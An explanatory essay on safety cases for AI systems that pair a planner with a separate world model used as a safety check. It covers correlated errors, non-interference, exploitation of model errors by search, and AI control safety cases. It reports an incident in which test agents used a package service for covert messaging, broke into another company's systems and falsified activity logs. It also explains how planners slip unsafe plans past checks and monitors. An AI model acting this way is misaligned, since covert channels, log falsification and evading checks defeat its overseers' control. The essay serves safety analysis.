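Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may partly be due to the questions, since the ones that strong models still miss may have one especially tempting wrong answer. But a developer who upgrades both the planner and the world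 model should expect each to make fewer errors and a larger proportion of those errors to be the same.

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they read the models' judgments from their internal activations. This made little difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them), because the models made so many errors that chance alone produced much of the overlap. In a safety case with much rarer errors, the same drop in correlation would be worth more:

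| Correlation between errors | Both parts fail, if each fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.10 (the worked example) | 1 in 917 |
| 0.26 (different families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 1 in 374 |
| 0.36 (same family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 1 in 273 |
| 0.39 (nine judges, Kohli) | 1 in 252 |
| 1 (same errors) | 1 in 100 |

The table assumes that correlations measured on test questions also apply to rare and dangerous mistakes. Nobody has shown that they do, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Still, a safety case that uses the 1 in 10,000 figure needs direct evidence of independence, and using different weights or suppliers does not provide it.

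### How engineers keep components apart

Safety engineers distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's fault causes another component to fail. For example, a car's music player might overwrite the memory of its braking software. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, "freedom from interference" means that no cascading failure between two components can violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires that no common-cause failure can violate one. To show freedom from interference, engineers check whether one program can corrupt another's memory, take its processor time or send it bad data.

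Aircraft makers often run several programs on one computer and use partitioning to keep them apart. Under ARINC 653, a common partitioning standard, each program has its own region of memory and fixed slots of processor time, and it can exchange messages only through channels engineers configured in advance. This keeps a fault in a maintenance program from delaying the flight controls.

A planner and a world model could have the same protections. Processor time is easy to overlook. If the check approves any plan it has not finished examining after ten seconds, a planner can get an unsafe plan through by making it long. But partitioning only stops cascading failures, so two perfectly partitioned networks that learned the same falsehood will both be wrong about it.

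The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the idea of keeping components apart a mathematical form in 1982. They called it non-interference, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that takes inputs one at a time:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

The machine starts in state s₀ and receives a sequence of inputs, α. Then someone in the role v asks it a question, a. The purge function deletes from α every input whose source must not influence v. The system is secure if deleting those inputs never changes the answer.

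For the delivery robot, α might be a morning's record of camera readings, planner queries and a switch of objective from parcel to blood sample. An auditor, v, then asks how likely the fast corridor is to be clear. Only the camera readings may influence the answer, so if it is 0.80 after the full record, it must still be 0.80 after a replay of the camera readings alone. A world model that adjusted its answers to fit the planner's earlier queries would fail this test.

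Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" lets engineers prove separation by checking conditions on single steps instead of testing every possible run. One such condition is that no planner input changes anything the auditor can detect. This is easy to prove for a world model that has fixed weights, keeps no memory of past queries and never receives the objective. The proof is less informative if the model keeps learning during deployment, because the planner decides where the robot goes and therefore what the cameras see. Replaying a run with the camera readings held fixed cannot reveal that influence.

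The sole channel needs a different definition, because the planner may affect the world as long as its plan goes through the check. Rushby's example is an encryption device. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, the address goes through a bypass, and nothing may reach the network by any other path. He notes that what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is "a separate problem". Similarly, engineers could prove that every plan goes through the check without learning whether the check is any good. The definition was hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a theorem in a later attempt by other researchers was also wrong.

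In practice, the assumption of a sole channel often fails because nobody recognized something else as a channel. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents working on cybersecurity exercises used a service for installing software packages to leave notes for agents in other test sessions, which were meant to be independent. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also reached the public internet through a flaw in the same service and broke into another company's systems. Some had worked out how to make the activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A check that relied on such a record would be applied to a different plan from the one the agents were carrying out.

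### Tests that could refute the separation premises

*Swapping the objective* tests goal independence while the system is running. Auditors save a situation, choose a fixed list of actions and query the world model about each one while they change the planner's objective. If the model returns probabilities directly, any difference beyond rounding refutes the premise. If it only generates sample futures, the auditors need enough samples to tell a real shift from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 0.80 to 0.85 requires about 900 samples under each objective. When plans are in text, the wording can reveal the goal ("rush the blood sample down the fast corridor"), so the auditors should vary the wording too.

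A biased world model can pass this test if its bias is the same under every objective. If engineers trained it alongside a planner that always wanted short trips, its forecasts for the fast corridor may have become too optimistic, and changing the objective afterwards won't correct them. So auditors also need to examine every gradient and selection step in the world model's history. They check whether the planner's success affected any parameter update or any choice between versions, because selection can introduce a bias without any gradient. If engineers train 20 world models on recorded data alone and keep the one with which the planner gets the best results, the planner's success has shaped the model. One such choice exerts only weak selection pressure, at most 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), but developers may make hundreds.

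The *causal test for agency* comes from *Discovering Agents* (2022) by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper's causal diagrams include the usual variables, such as actions and outcomes, as well as "mechanisms", the rules that determine each variable's value. To test a system, researchers change the mechanism that links its actions to outcomes, let the system adapt, usually by retraining it, and check whether its rule for choosing actions has changed. If the fast corridor no longer led to the ward, a retrained planner would stop using it, so the planner counts as an agent.

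A world model should not qualify, because its forecasts should change when the facts change but not when only the consequences of forecasting change. Engineers could test this by training two copies on the same corridor records. Any forecast below 0.5 from the first copy would take the robot out of service for the day, while the second copy's forecasts would have no effect. The two copies should make the same forecasts, apart from random variation in training. Larger differences can arise only if the consequences feed back into training, for instance because engineers discard versions whose robots are often out of service. The test has to use facts that the forecast cannot alter. If porters clear the corridor whenever they see a low number on a screen, an accurate forecast has to take that into account.

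To test whether the submitted plan is the planner's only channel of influence, auditors can *discard the plan*. They run the planner normally, throw away everything it submits, and compare its surroundings with those from a run with the planner switched off. Files, network traffic, the activity record and the behaviour of later sessions should look the same in both runs. This comparison would have revealed the agents' notes in the package service, but only if it had covered that service.

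All four tests can find a failure but can't rule one out. A planner might use a hidden channel only when doing so helps it achieve its objective, and a world model might be biased only in situations that the auditors didn't save. Even if a system passes, its planner and world model may share a blind spot, because each could have learned it separately from similar data.

### What frontier developers argue instead

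Published safety cases for frontier models rest on other premises, since a single language model usually does both the planning and the predicting. One approach is to argue that a model lacks the skills to cause severe harm, which works only until models gain those skills. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models had the skills they would need to get round oversight, and argued that the tested models were very unlikely to cause severe harm that way because they lacked them.

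Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, relies more on evidence about the model's behaviour. It argues that the model is unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, and that its limited abilities and Anthropic's monitoring would make sabotage harder. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Lu and Bengio propose a design in which one component plans and a separate predictor estimates the harm, but it is meant for future systems and is not a safety case for an existing one. They describe the additional controls around the predictor as only "partially independent".

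A third approach, AI control, drops the assumption that the model is trustworthy. Tomek Korbak and colleagues' *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025) considers an agent that might try to leak secret data from the company that runs it. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to leak the data, and the company measures how often its safeguards fail to stop them. That failure rate includes the effect of any blind spot the red team finds in the monitor, so the company doesn't have to multiply two error rates and assume they are independent. The argument depends instead on the red team's attacks being at least as good as the real agent's. Engineers could test a separated system in the same way, by rewarding the planner for getting unsafe plans past the check and counting how many get through.

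## Does a planner that searches hard find the world model's errors?

A planner that searches hard usually does find the world model's errors. A plan's forecast can be good because the plan is good, or because the world model is wrong about it. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a planner chooses a plan that looks good only because of such an error. This can happen without shared weights, joint training or a leak through the interface, so a system can fully satisfy the goal independence premise and still have the problem. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most.

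### The best of a million forecasts

Suppose the delivery robot can take any of N routes, each of which really takes 10 minutes. The world model's forecast for each route contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a minute. The planner picks the route with the shortest forecast. Since the routes are equally good, its choice depends only on the errors.

The winner is the route with the largest error in its favour. The probability that this error is below x standard deviations is

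P(largest error < x) = Φ(x)ᴺ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. About 1 error in 100 exceeds 2.3 standard deviations, so the largest of 100 errors should be somewhere near that. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 2.5. For a million routes the average is 4.9.

| Routes compared | Winner's expected error, in standard deviations | Forecast for the winner | True time |
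|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9.2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,024 (ten junctions) | 3.2 | 8.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 7.6 minutes | 10 minutes |

An auditor who timed a random sample of these routes would find no bias in the model, but the forecast for the chosen route is still too optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

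Errors of this kind are mostly a nuisance. They grow slowly with the size of the search, and if the routes' true times also vary, with a standard deviation of one minute, about four fifths of the chosen route's apparent advantage is real. Searching more routes then still finds faster ones. Neighbouring routes also share corridors and therefore errors, so a million routes contain far fewer than a million independent errors.

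Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose staff avoid a passage behind the operating theatres because automatic doors swing out into it. The robot's records show that the passage is always empty but contain nothing about the doors, so the world model forecasts a fast, safe trip. If 1 route in 10,000 uses the passage, and any such route beats all the others on forecast time, the probability that the planner picks one is

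1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

This is 1% for a search of 100 routes, about 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for a million. In the safety case for davidad's architecture, the example set m, the probability that the forecast for the submitted plan misses a danger, at 1 in 10,000. An auditor who tested random routes here would also get 1 in 10,000, but for a planner that compares 1,000 routes, the correct value of m is nearly a thousand times higher.

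Planners that follow gradients can find such errors sooner, because they don't have to find them by chance. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this kind of planning drives a world model into states that were rare or absent in its training, where its predictions can be badly wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) analyses failed plans as adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has optimized to fool a neural network. It cites an experiment by Boney and colleagues in which, as the planner kept revising its plan, the predicted return stayed high while the true return fell.

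### Fireballs that went out

The best-known early demonstration is *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a simple version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of random play, trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the game that the world model generated, and then moved the controller to the real game.

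In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put the fireball out. These tricks worked only in the world model's version of the game. As in Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing system, the controller was trained separately from the world model but could read its hidden state. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

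Their remedy was to make the learned game more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the world model's samples vary. A trick that depends on one precise error works less reliably when the samples vary more.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
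| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost the maximum in the learned game but slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which average 210. The controller did little to cause the result at 0.10, because at that setting the monsters never fired whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training, although its scores varied widely (standard deviation 556).

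The scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone choosing by those scores alone would have picked 0.10. Only trials in the real game showed that 1.15 was better. Such trials are easy to run in a video game, but where failures do serious damage, avoiding real trials is one of the main reasons for having a world model.

### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

Control researchers wrote about controllers exploiting uncertain models in the 1990s. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general theory. It calls a world model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the one that scores higher in the model scores lower in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable once the policies can vary continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly, and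 cases where all policies are equally good. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

The theorem leaves open how bad the reversals are, and many may be trivial. A second result limits their size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the designers can tolerate reversals of up to ε in total reward. Let δ be the most by which the model misstates the probability of any event in the next step, in the worst state and for the worst action. Reversals larger than ε are then impossible as long as the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count, is at most

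H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the worst error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 101 steps, which is only about nine times as long. The formula is also hard to use, because δ is the worst error anywhere, including in situations that nobody has recorded. In the hospital, the swing doors alone could make δ close to 1, even if the model were very accurate everywhere else.

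### Charging for uncertainty

Instead of shortening the horizon, designers can make the planner avoid predictions that the model has little basis for. This approach, called pessimism, is common in offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which the world model learns from a fixed set of recordings and the planner cannot try anything out. MOPO, an influential method from 2020, replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

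r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how uncertain the model is about the outcome of taking action a in state s, and λ sets how large the penalty for that uncertainty is. Engineers often train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as u.

Suppose five models forecast 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 minutes for the robot's usual route, and 3, 4, 5, 11 and 12 minutes for a short cut. The short cut has the better average, 7 minutes against 8. The standard deviations are 0.14 minutes for the usual route and 3.7 for the short cut, so with λ = 1 the penalized times are about 8.1 and 10.7 minutes, and the planner takes the usual route. MOReL, another method from 2020, is stricter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it as sending the imagined agent into a state it can never leave whenever a transition is too uncertain.

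If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, a plan's score is a lower bound on its real result. A harder search then raises that bound, and the optimizer's curse does no damage. But the penalty measures disagreement among models, which is only a stand-in for error. Five models trained on the same records would all predict that the passage with the swing doors is empty and safe. Their predictions would match, so the penalty would be close to zero.

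*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how well disagreement stands in for error in the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Disagreement among the model's five prediction heads ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. So a designer can use disagreement to see which predictions are worse but still has to guess λ.

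Guessing too high a penalty also causes trouble. In one of Singh's other simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step.

### Falling robots and a teleporting box

Learned simulators have moved from video games to robotics. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) surveys systems that train robot policies on simulated experience instead of physical trial and error. Training a policy this way is a form of search, because the policy tries many behaviours inside the simulator and training reinforces those that score well.

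Singh rebuilt the ANYmal simulator from the 200 seconds of walking that its designers had released. Policies trained inside the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when Singh tested them in a conventional physics simulation. They had reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the designers' own policy did, and that data contained no falls. The uncertainty penalty did not solve the problem, since one of the two policies trained with it stood still and the other fell every time.

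A second experiment suggests that ordinary accuracy tests can favor simulators that produce failing policies. Singh took the designers' released simulator, in which policies did learn to walk, and made 18 copies, each adjusted slightly with data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Those 13 included the three copies with the smallest short-range errors. Running a trusted walking policy inside each simulator was a much better test, but a team building its first simulator may not have such a policy.

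The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, tested only in simulation. Even the best policies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes, partly because Singh trained them on a 2017 laptop and had to stop early. Some of the 13 failures may have causes other than exploitation. The results don't establish how often learned simulators fail, but they show that a simulator can predict recorded data better without being safer to optimize against.

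The exploits are easier to see in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a world model trained on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot. Training soon exposed flaws in the world model. If the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose, the imagined box teleported into its grip. In another exploit, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

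Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded the box staying where it was, and retrained the world model on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 more hours of data, the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10.

Exploitation of the world model's errors can therefore be fixed when the task is narrow and failure does little harm. A hospital can't send its robot through swing doors to learn whether it will injure the people behind them. A seventh round also doesn't prove that an eighth would find no errors. The method also lets the planner influence the world model by affecting which data it is trained on, although the model is still trained for accuracy.

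Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the search for flaws part of training. Their simulator learns in a game against a policy that searches for the places where the simulator is most wrong. In their experiments, this reduced errors in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, which is useful but still leaves much of the error.

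Designers can also limit how much the world model's errors grow. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a model that generates video. Such a model may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, and a controller rewarded for imagined successes will learn to produce them. Training also moves the controller's actions away from those in the data the video model learned from, as the follow-up *WoVR+* (2026) also notes. Jiang and colleagues started many imagined runs just before the critical moment, so that errors had less time to build up. They also retrained the video model once on data from the improved controller.

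On a standard set of simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method, which used a learned model as if it were an ordinary simulator, reached 50.9% with the same amount of data. On the longest tasks, the earlier method left the success rate at 13.8%, while Jiang and colleagues' method raised it to 35.8%. The difference fits the theory that errors do more damage over longer horizons.

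All these experiments measured failure at a task, not harm. But if a safety check relies on a world model, a planner can exploit the model's errors to pass the check, just as it can exploit them to earn a reward. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploitation by a policy the most stringent test of a learned simulator, since it can reveal errors that passive comparison with recordings misses.

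### Does a guarantee need an accurate model?

Guaranteed Safe AI relies on proofs about a world model, so its critics have focused on whether the model can be good enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

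The dangers that worry people most, such as engineered viruses and manipulation, involve human bodies and minds. Dickson points out that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving safety relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem. "You've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches a reality that is partly unknown. He would rather researchers spent the time examining particular threats directly.

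Some of this criticism targets stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dickson thinks advocates are promising failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. They answer the general objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

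Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, has answered the critics in more detail, arguing mainly that the model has to be sound, which is different from being precise. For example, instead of predicting exactly where a patient will be in one second, a sound model may predict only that she will be within two metres of where she is now. Engineers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't. If no future that the model allows is harmful, no real future is either.

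Suppose that in the delivery robot's model, patients can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, continues each movement for half a second before it can brake, and takes another half second to stop. In that time it travels 0.75 metres and a patient travels at most 2 metres. If nobody is within 2.75 metres at the start, the robot cannot run into anyone before it stops. The proof does not depend on what patients want or where they are going.

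Over ten seconds the same patient could be anywhere within 20 metres, so almost no plan would pass. Ammann therefore suggests guarantees that cover short periods and are renewed repeatedly. The robot also has a simple, trusted *backup controller* that can only brake. The planner needs to prove only that the backup controller will still be able to stop in time after the robot's next movement, not that the whole route is safe.

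A third safeguard, *runtime monitoring*, compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If a child runs past at 3 metres per second, the model is wrong, and the monitor hands control to the backup.

Ammann thinks this approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but considers it unpromising for chatbots. That considerably narrows her disagreement with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. They still disagree about how many of the dangerous uses of AI fall within well-understood areas, and how soon AI tools could help make other areas well understood.

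### A proof against a strong search

One strength of Ammann's reply, which the experiments with learned simulators might obscure, is that a proof covering every future the world model allows stays valid however the planner found its plan. If what actually happens is always among those futures, a planner that compares a million routes is as safe as one that compares two. Testing cannot give this guarantee, because a stronger search can always find a plan unlike those tested.

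The remaining risk is that the model leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on safety of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, where ε is the model's error rate on the steps the planner will choose. But engineers measure ε on steps already tried. If they measure 1 in 100,000 but the planner tends to pick steps where the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the bound for 1,000 steps falls from 99% to 37%.

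There is reason to expect a planner to favour plans with dangers the model omits, because only the dangers the model includes lower a plan's score. Wide safety margins strengthen this preference. If the robot has to stay 2.75 metres from everyone, most busy corridors fail the check, while the empty passage with the swing doors passes easily. davidad's rule that the planner may see nothing except the model would not prevent this, since the planner chooses the passage for its score alone.

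A stricter check can make a dangerous choice more likely even if the planner doesn't optimize among the plans that pass. Suppose 1 route in 100 passes because it is safe, and 1 in 10,000 passes only because the model lacks the doors. A planner that picks at random among the passing routes will pick a dangerous one about 1% of the time. If wider margins reduce the safe routes to 1 in 1,000 but don't exclude any of the dangerous ones, this rises to about 9%. Picking at random is still much safer than taking the fastest passing route, which would go through the doors. This supports the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues for specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, provided the planner stops searching once it has satisfied them.

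Pessimism would help if the model allowed the widest range of outcomes where its designers know least, so that an unfamiliar passage failed the check until somebody had inspected it. This is possible in a building with a floor plan, but much harder when the designers can't list what they haven't inspected.

Short horizons and backup controllers limit the damage from an omission in the world model, because errors have less time to build up and the robot can stop as soon as its sensors detect a door moving. Both depend on a smaller model, mainly of braking and nearby movement, which engineers can test thoroughly. Even that model can contain errors that a search would favour. For example, if it ignores wet floors, the search will prefer freshly mopped corridors because people are avoiding them.

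Monitoring works when an error triggers a warning before it causes harm, but a reliable alarm is difficult to build. Singh tried two checks on the ANYmal simulators. One measured how fast small differences grew inside the simulator, and the other tested whether the predicted joint angles agreed with the predicted joint speeds. Both ranked some groups of simulators well, but neither worked as an alarm during operation. Some harms also give no signal. A robot can carry an infection from one ward to another while every trip matches its forecast in distance, time and clearance.

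## What happens to the boundary when the two parts are trained together?

Training the planner and the world model together can create errors in the world model that favour the planner, whereas a planner that searches a finished world model can only find errors that are already there. In *end-to-end training*, engineers adjust all the components at once to improve the final result, so the world model's parameters shift in whatever direction helps the planner. Using separate weights or a narrow interface doesn't prevent this.

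### How a task loss reaches the world model

Suppose the delivery robot's world model is a network with parameters θ. It outputs q, the probability that the fast corridor is clear. One round of joint training has five steps:

1. The world model computes q and passes it to the planner.
2. The planner uses q to work out an expected trip time and choose a corridor.
3. A formula called the *task loss* scores the result, with lower scores for shorter trips.
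4. The training program works backwards. It calculates how the loss would change with the planner's output, how that output would change with q, and how q would change with each parameter in θ.
5. The program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The fourth step multiplies three slopes:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂q × ∂q/∂θ

Here L is the task loss and a is the planner's output. The product determines how the world model changes, but two of its three factors depend on the objective and the planner, not on the corridor.

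If an interface passes one number forward, training can pass one slope back through it, which is enough for one part to influence how the other learns. This can happen even if q is rounded to two decimals. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves a rounded number the same, so engineers use *straight-through gradients*, which calculate the slope as if the rounding step weren't there. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) uses them to train DreamerV2, a game-playing agent whose world model describes situations in discrete categories.

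### From 0.7 to 0.9

Suppose the fast corridor is really clear on 70% of trips, and engineers train the world model for accuracy and speed at once. The accuracy term is (q − 0.7)², the squared gap between the prediction and the truth. For speed, they use the forecast trip time. A clear trip takes 2 minutes and a blocked one 12, so the forecast is 2q + 12(1 − q), or 12 − 10q minutes. If they charge 0.04 for each forecast minute, the charge is 0.48 − 0.4q. The constant 0.48 has no effect on training, so the world model minimizes

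(q − 0.7)² − 0.4q

The slope of this expression is 2(q − 0.7) − 0.4, which is zero at q = 0.9. Training for accuracy alone would have given q = 0.7. The preference for speed has raised the prediction by 0.2, even though the corridor is no clearer than before.

More data won't correct this error. If the true chance is p and the weight on q is w, the answer is p + w/2 no matter how many trips the log contains. The table shows what happens in corridors with other true chances if the forecast for the slow corridor stays at its true average of 5.2 minutes.

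| True chance of being clear | Prediction after joint training | Forecast trip | Real average trip | Robot's choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | Fast | Fast |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes | Fast | Slow |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 5.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes | Fast | Slow |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 6.0 minutes | 8.0 minutes | Slow | Slow |

In the first row, the robot still makes the right choice, so nobody watching its trips would notice a problem. But if the specification allows at most a 0.15 chance of meeting a bed, a safety check would wrongly pass the plan, because the forecast is 0.10 while the true chance is 0.30.

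Scoring real trips instead of forecast ones would have removed the reward for overly optimistic forecasts, but it wouldn't have made the forecasts accurate. Suppose there is no accuracy term, and the planner takes the fast corridor more often when q is higher. If the fast corridor is clear 70% of the time, it averages 5.0 minutes against 5.2 for the slow one, so a higher q shortens real trips and training pushes q towards 1. If it is clear only 60% of the time, it is slower on average and training pushes q towards 0. Training rewards the world model for helping the planner shorten trips, so q comes to indicate which corridor to take rather than how likely the fast one is to be clear.

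### Accurate models that plan badly

Engineers have a good reason to train the parts together anyway. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers usually train a world model to predict the next step accurately, but then judge the system by its reward. They call this *objective mismatch*, because more accurate predictions don't reliably lead to higher reward.

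Researchers trained 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert performance tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend between reward and accuracy on data covering the whole range of situations.

In another experiment, the researchers took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. They altered only the last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy rose slightly, so an auditor relying on accuracy would have preferred the sabotaged model. Changes to the model that favour the planner could be just as hard to detect.

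Chu and colleagues define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. There is also a theoretical case for plain prediction. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that one-step predictions can in principle supply everything the model and the policy need to learn. But real systems have limited data and network capacity, and the survey calls the interaction between model learning and policy optimization a substantial research gap.

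How much the mismatch matters also depends on what the system is for. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), it is often acceptable for a single task, where a world model fitted closely to the agent's own experience is good enough. When the environment changes, dealing with the mismatch becomes critical. A hospital changes all the time, so a safety case for the delivery robot can't assume the mismatch is acceptable.

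### Right about value, wrong about the world

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a world model should be right about whatever its planner will use, and may ignore the rest. Their definition starts from a one-step look-ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

From state s, the policy π picks an action A, which earns the reward r and leads to a next state S′. The function v gives each state a value, and γ discounts the value of the next state. The expectation E[r + γv(S′)] averages over the policy's actions and the model's predictions. Two models are *value equivalent* for chosen sets of policies and value functions if this expectation is the same in both models for every state s and every policy and function in the sets.

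Suppose the fast corridor is clear with probability 0.70, blocked by a bed with probability 0.25, and blocked by a fallen patient with probability 0.05. If either obstacle is there, the robot has to back out and the trip takes 12 minutes. A simplified model gives probabilities of 0.70 for a clear corridor, 0.30 for a bed and zero for a patient. It predicts the same average trip as an accurate model, 5.0 minutes, so the two are equivalent for a value function that counts only minutes, and training on trip times doesn't favor either. But a safety check that has to protect people on the floor can't rely on the simplified model, which leaves out the 0.05 probability of a fallen patient.

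Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as engineers add policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. For a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, 10 suitably independent policies and 1,000 independent value functions are enough to identify the true model. A robot trained on delivery times has far fewer constraints. Engineers can add a value function for fallen patients only if someone has anticipated that case.

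The principle's defenders regard the omissions as an advantage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues also prove that fitting the data as accurately as possible can fail to find a model that is exactly right for planning, even when the network can represent one. Wang and colleagues object on safety grounds that two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a variable the system needs to choose between safe actions.

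### MuZero outside its own habits

MuZero has the clearest example of a world model trained purely to support a planner. The model learns only by predicting rewards, values and moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues train it to predict these five steps ahead and take the targets for the moves from MuZero's own search, so the planner's output becomes training data for the world model.

A planner and world model trained together can be very robust on the task they were trained for. At Go, MuZero played as well as a system that searched with the real rules, even when both had 10 seconds per move and MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds.

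He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared the total reward forecast by MuZero's learned model with the total reward that followed. They trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on a moon-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The forecasts were very accurate for one or two steps under MuZero's own policy, but the errors were larger over more steps and for sequences of actions that MuZero would rarely choose. In pole balancing and the moon-landing game, models saved early in training gave inaccurate forecasts for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

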